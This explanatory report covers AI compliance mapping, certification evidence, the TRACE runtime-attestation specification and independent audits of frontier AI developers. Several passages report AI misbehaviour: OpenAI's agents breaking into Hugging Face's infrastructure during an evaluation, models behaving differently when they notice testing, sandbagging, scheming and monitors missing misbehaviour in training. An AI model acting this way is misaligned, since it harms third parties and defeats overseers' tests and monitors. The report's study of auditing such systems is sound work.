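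| Legal clause compared with the control | What this means | Does meeting the control satisfy the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both make the same demands | Yes |
| Subset | The control demands everything in the clause, and more | Yes |
| Superset | The clause demands everything in the control, and more | Only in part |
| Intersects | They share some demands, and each has others | Only in part |
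| No relationship | They share no demands | No |

A control fully covers a legal clause only if it requires everything the clause requires.

The mapper also has to choose whether to compare requirements by their wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST rules on digital identities that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Their wording only intersects, but their meaning is equal if the two documents use those words for the same people. A table can therefore mislead readers if it marks two requirements as "equal" without giving the basis for the comparison.

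Compliance with a law depends mostly on results. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. Most mappers would link this requirement to a company control that requires a documented procedure for human oversight, because both cover the same subject. But the company could have an excellent procedure and still lack a working way to interrupt the system.

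Two competent mappers can disagree about such a pair. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample before the mapping continues, to limit individual bias and inconsistency.

### Why overlaps don't chain

There are too many frameworks to compare every pair by hand. Ten frameworks make 45 pairs, but linking nine of them to the tenth takes only nine tables. Software can infer the remaining mappings by joining these tables, though the inferences may be wrong. For example, if a company's control maps to NIST's framework, and NIST's framework maps to the AI Act, the software would report that the control maps to the Act.

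This can go completely wrong. Take three invented requirements:

- A, a law: keep logs for six months, and let a person stop the system.
- B, a framework: keep logs for six months, and review risks every year.
- C, a company's control: review risks every year, and train staff.

Frameworks A and B both require logs, and B and C both require a yearly review. But A and C share no requirements, and a company that complies fully with C may have no logs and no way to stop its system.

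Overlap percentages between pairs of frameworks don't show exactly how many requirements all three share. If framework B has ten requirements and shares six with A and six with C, at least two must be common to all three (6 + 6 − 10). If B shares five with each, there may be none. Multiplying the two percentages would only give a guess in either case.

Some relationships can be chained. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. Software can safely join those links, provided that the requirements in both tables were judged on the same basis. It can't safely join two "intersects" links, or links whose type the crosswalk doesn't specify.

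The second type of mapping in NIST's method records whether one requirement helps to achieve another. Scarfone and colleagues warn that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C, because each table has its own purpose and assumptions. They also advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships in most cases. An empty cell therefore doesn't prove that two requirements are unrelated, and the number of filled cells isn't meant to measure compliance.

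### From 90% to 12.5%

Compliance dashboards often show a percentage. If a law has 40 clauses and a company has linked at least one existing control to 36 of them, its dashboard shows 90%.

Someone then reads the 36 links and finds that only 12 controls cover everything their clause requires, while the other 24 cover part of it. An auditor has tested five of the 12 complete controls in operation, for example by checking that the system keeps its logs. For the other seven, the company has only a written policy.

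| What the company can show | Clauses | Share of the law's clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Some control is linked to the clause | 36 | 90% |
| The control covers the whole clause | 12 | 30% |
| An auditor has also tested the control in operation | 5 | 12.5% |

The company may be doing better than 12.5% suggests. Several partial controls can jointly cover a clause, and an untested control may work perfectly well. The lower figure measures how much the company has demonstrated, while the dashboard measures how much it has found something to say about. (Neither measures risk. One of the four clauses with no control at all might be the one that prevents most of the harm.)

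The gap can widen when auditors rely on one another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct auditors to obtain existing SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports as evidence of independent assessment. This avoids repeating work, and the guidelines sensibly add that auditors should confirm that the reports covered the model's training environment and data. They also call for direct evidence, such as records showing that a sample of models went through adversarial testing before release. But an auditor in a hurry could accept the earlier reports and stop there, repeating their conclusions even if those had no real evidence behind them.

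### Do certified organisations cause less harm?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on outcomes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed an assessment that examines both how a team builds an AI system and how the system performs. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They relied on the widely accepted premise that processes shape how systems behave, and did not try to show that better processes cause better results. They wrote that proving the premise would take long studies across several fields.

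Researchers have done such studies on older management-system standards. As with AIUC-1, they have to separate the effect of the certificate from existing differences between organisations that apply for one and those that don't.

Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 5. Before the first group was certified, it had 4 and the second group had 5. Half of today's gap existed before certification, so it reflects selection. The other half appeared afterwards and is likely the effect of certification, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

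Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) compared American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced, with similar uncertified ones. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and certification was then followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses. This is probably the most encouraging result for a standard of this type, because the auditors checked procedures, yet fewer people got hurt. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else, such as a new safety-minded manager, could have led to both the certificate and the improvement.

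Potoski and Prakash (2005) found something similar for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that sets no limits on pollution. Among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major polluters under the Clean Air Act, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier emissions, compliance records and the fact that facilities chose whether to join. The facilities reported their own emissions, and no second team rechecked the figures, as one did in Gujarat.

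An average can also hide facilities that changed very little. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied how thoroughly certified facilities had implemented ISO 14001. Some had passed their audits without putting the standard into daily practice, which is known as decoupling. Facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, but a buyer could not have told them apart by the certificate alone.

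Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is narrower. It requires five technical measures, including firewalls, prompt software updates and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's systems.

The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. For selection alone to explain this, certified companies would have had to be less than a twelfth as likely to claim even without certification (1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5). The required measures probably explain part of the difference, since they block common attacks, but the figure doesn't compare companies before and after certification. Small British companies can also get a modest insurance policy free with the certificate. If the comparison includes those policies,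 some holders may not have claimed because they forgot they were insured or had a loss too small to be worth claiming for.

If careful companies are more likely to seek certification, a certificate can help a buyer find a careful supplier even if certification itself doesn't make companies more careful. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know how much it improves companies' practices, and even a well-measured effect among volunteers may shrink when reluctant companies have to join.

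It is also unclear how far these results apply to AI. Employers record injuries in a fairly standard way, but there is no comparable count of harms from AI systems. A factory also changes slowly enough for last year's procedures to remain relevant, which may not be true of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 may work as well as OHSAS 18001 seems to have done, but the evidence for OHSAS 18001 can't establish that.

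No study seems to have measured whether mapping one framework onto another reduces harm, for AI or for anything else. The studies above measured certified organisations, and their findings may not apply to mappings, because a company can link its certificate to a second framework without changing anything it does. A researcher could start with the easier question of how often experts agree when they map the same two documents separately.

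### What mappings are good for

Mappings are still useful for avoiding duplicate work. Suppose a company has to meet three frameworks with 50 requirements each, 30 of them shared by all three. Its staff might collect evidence 150 times without a mapping, but only 90 times with one (30 for the shared requirements and 60 for the rest). The company could spend the time it saves on testing its systems.

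A mapping can also show a company what it hasn't done. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, told a webinar audience that the European quality-management standard, EN 18286, would build on ISO/IEC 42001, so certified companies should have a head start. For them, the most valuable rows in a table comparing the two standards are those marked "intersects" or left blank, because they show where work remains, and a dashboard that shows every link as green hides them.

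Mapping can also help the people who write standards. Scarfone and colleagues note that comparing two documents line by line often exposes ambiguous wording and duplicated requirements, and they ask mappers to report these problems. Mappers who carefully compared the tax-data rules that Stevens and colleagues criticised with newer guidance could have caught some of the outdated ones, though careless mappers would have linked each old rule to the new one without reporting the problem.

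### TRACE and signed records of what an agent did

Most evidence behind a mapping consists of policies, screenshots and reports, which describe what should happen or what was happening when someone checked. An open specification called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to replace some of these documents with records that computers sign while an AI agent is running. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, now governs it.

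TRACE relies on processors that can run software in encrypted memory, which even the cloud company operating the machine can't read. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. The TRACE record links the signed hash to the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. An auditor or customer can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software.

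In the 40-clause example, such records could help with the seven complete controls that nobody had tested. If a policy forbids an agent from using a payment tool, signed records can show for every run, not just a sample, whether the policy was active and whether the agent used the tool. That would be a big improvement on a written policy.

OPAQUE illustrates the need with a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is correct, though OPAQUE also sells the kind of computing that TRACE requires. Even a trustworthy record of the break-in would have helped investigators more than it would have helped Hugging Face, unless software had been checking the records and stopping the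 agents as they ran.

A valid signature also doesn't show whether the policy was good. An agent can follow an approved policy exactly and still reject qualified job applicants, and TRACE would record that it followed the policy. TRACE wouldn't help with the 24 clauses that the company's controls only partly cover, because the policy that the processor signs doesn't include the missing requirements.

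The hardware can also fail. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated this type of protection on both AMD and Intel processors, and a company under audit would have the same access if it owned the machine. If the company defeated the protection, the system would produce a genuine signature on a false record, as with Nikon's camera.

TRACE's software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the total doesn't show how many companies use it. None of the frameworks discussed here yet requires records like TRACE's.

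## Independent audits of frontier AI companies

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to assess than the maker of a single AI agent, because they train the models that others build on and often use new models internally long before selling them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine each of these companies as a whole. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

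The auditors would use confidential information to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true. They would also compare its conduct with its own published commitments, the law and good industry practice. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: people misusing AI, AI systems misbehaving, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

### What a test of one model misses

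An auditor can assess one model accurately and still misjudge the company, because a developer typically has many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who sees only the flagship chatbot can miss a riskier system.

Security has a similar problem. A company may protect its public service well but take less care in storing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

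Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some models also notice when someone is testing them, which can change how they behave.

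Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company uses its chips could reveal a large undisclosed training run. Interviews could show who approves a release, what pressure people were under when they wrote a safety document, and whether staff routinely cut corners.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An independent audit of a frontier AI company could take a few weeks or several years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditor checked rather than took on trust.

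| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Conclusions about that system, relying heavily on the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, training logs, computing records, safety documents and staff | Conclusions about key systems and wider company practice |
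| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full model internals and any area of concern | Company-wide conclusions that allow for possible deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance | Conclusions that rule out serious deception |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The auditor can read the model's written reasoning and test the model with its safety filters off, but relies mostly on the company's statements about how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice in January 2026.

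An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. Suppose a company misreported five of its 50 reported tests. An auditor who repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five, but the chance could be zero if the company picks the ten.

The AAL-2 auditor also looks for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers get the same model that was audited. This check would guard against the kind of substitution PIP made with its gel. Still, auditors at the first two levels are more likely to find honest mistakes than fraud.

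At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and can investigate any suspicion. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive them, and monitors it continuously. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade", presumably meaning that rival governments could rely on it. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

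An investor who knew what the levels meant would see from "AAL-1" that the auditor had not tried to rule out deception. Certificates usually leave out this kind of limit. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold, since a finding about a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Paying and policing the auditors

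Developers currently pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

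A few rich developers could easily finance a central audit fund like the one in Gujarat, but there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

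Several authors work for organisations that could gain from the proposal, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. Another, Rajiv Dattani, co-founded AIUC. Their involvement is a reason to include people from outside the field on the body that oversees them, but not to dismiss the proposal, since they are also some of the people who know most about testing AI systems.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

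In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving this access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

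Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. It can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had begun working at Anthropic before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

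METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors may have less time to notice problems. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

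METR also checked one of Anthropic's own safety claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

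The public statement may have been literally true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the private evidence supported. No test of a finished model would have revealed this. METR also published a disagreement with a company whose cooperation it needs, which is a good sign.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since details of training methods are valuable to competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

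METR's access was closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but its main assessment addressed only one question. The assessment did not establish, for example, whether Anthropic keeps its weights secure or whether the company would catch a model misbehaving internally.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work with the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks.

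| Assessor | Main question | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did its monitors miss it? | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks, one public report |
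| Goodfire | What can researchers learn from inside a model during training? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.)

These are sensible questions, and OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate them. But Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides which extra requests to grant, though Transluce can report what it asked for and whether OpenAI refused.

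Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter employees from reporting concerns.

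Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This reduces the risk of publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from insiders. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which makes refusing more awkward, but readers still don't learn what the employee said.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models are a large part of the reason to put assessors inside companies. The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some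 people with power over OpenAI should see the parts withheld from the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable if the finding would help an attacker. It is harder to justify if the finding is that OpenAI has broken a promise, because nobody could exploit that like a security hole.

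Even so, the terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers also approved which confidential information METR could disclose.

The OpenAI pilots are too new to judge by their results. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027.

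### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

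Goodfire is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence, but a company that its client considered buying is an odd choice of independent assessor.

Evaluators that refuse fees avoid the usual conflict of interest of being paid by the company they audit, but they still depend on developers for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. He also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He suspects that METR might have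 to turn down the work if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

Gyges is right that METR can't act like a bank regulator. It can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run, and Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement. But he goes too far in suggesting that METR is no meaningful check. Removing its staff soon after a damaging report would embarrass a company that had publicly promised to host them, and METR's November reports show that its findings can be unwelcome. The more realistic danger is that evaluators gradually soften their reports to be invited back.

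Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is probably financially independent, but its operational independence is more doubtful because Anthropic supplies the tokens, equipment, workspace and data.

OpenAI has even more say over the Transluce pilot, because it must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but has no outside body to appeal to.

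Longer arrangements might make evaluators worry less about being invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's pilots are short by comparison, though Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

### Standards boards and licensed auditors

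OpenAI defended its programme by telling NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It hopes to help establish best practices as it learns from the pilots. But outsiders may not trust practices written by the companies being audited.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that standards led by industry lack credibility and calls for independent boards to write the rules and keep them up to date. Such a board could compare what different developers allow evaluators to do and ask why one evaluator can read internal messages while another can't.

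Developers object that fixed rules would go out of date too quickly. This is a reasonable concern about technical tests, because attacks that challenged last year's models may be trivial for this year's. A standing board would address it by revising the tests often.

Many of the disputed terms don't depend on the latest model. A rule that evaluators may speak to any employee, or that a company can't remove a finding because it is embarrassing, would probably last for years. Transluce plans to report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. So OpenAI's claim that there are no standards is slightly too strong, though AEF-1 doesn't settle how much access a developer should give.

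In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied whether AI assurance should become a licensed profession. Under a licensing system, an auditor who signed a careless report could lose the right to practise, even if the client was happy with it. This would give auditors a stronger reason to resist clients who wanted a favourable answer.

The case against licensing is that the field is young and has few experts. If an examination rewarded knowledge of paperwork, it could favour large accounting firms over small groups that are better at investigating models. A licence also doesn't guarantee thorough work, as the AICPA's worries about rushed SOC 2 reports suggest.

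Licensing also leaves open what happens to people harmed by a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave a gap in liability. A complete exemption would block claims like those PIP's patients brought against TÜV.

### The Illinois duty and Anthropic's bill

AI developers can currently replace evaluators they dislike or stop inviting evaluators at all. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will remove the second option for large frontier developers by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Auditors can check whether developers follow these frameworks, but the publication requirement doesn't itself require an audit.

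The value of the Illinois audits will depend on details such as how independence is defined and what period each audit covers. The definition needs to cover more than money, because an evaluator that refuses all fees can still rely on the developer for access, as METR does. A large accounting firm that charges a fee can also be rich enough to survive losing the client. Companies may replace their best model several times between yearly audits, so a good audit would examine the whole year, not just the systems in use during the visit.

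If a law requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors, it could create a market for easy reports, as customer demand did for SOC 2. Regulators could make that less likely by having some audits rechecked, as in Gujarat.

Congress may settle the licensing question before Illinois's first audits. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without licensing, groups such as METR could continue their work without waiting for a new agency to approve them, but there would be no licence to revoke if an evaluator repeatedly missed serious problems.

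The leaked bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Until Congress votes on a final text, developers can't be sure which state duties will still apply in 2028.
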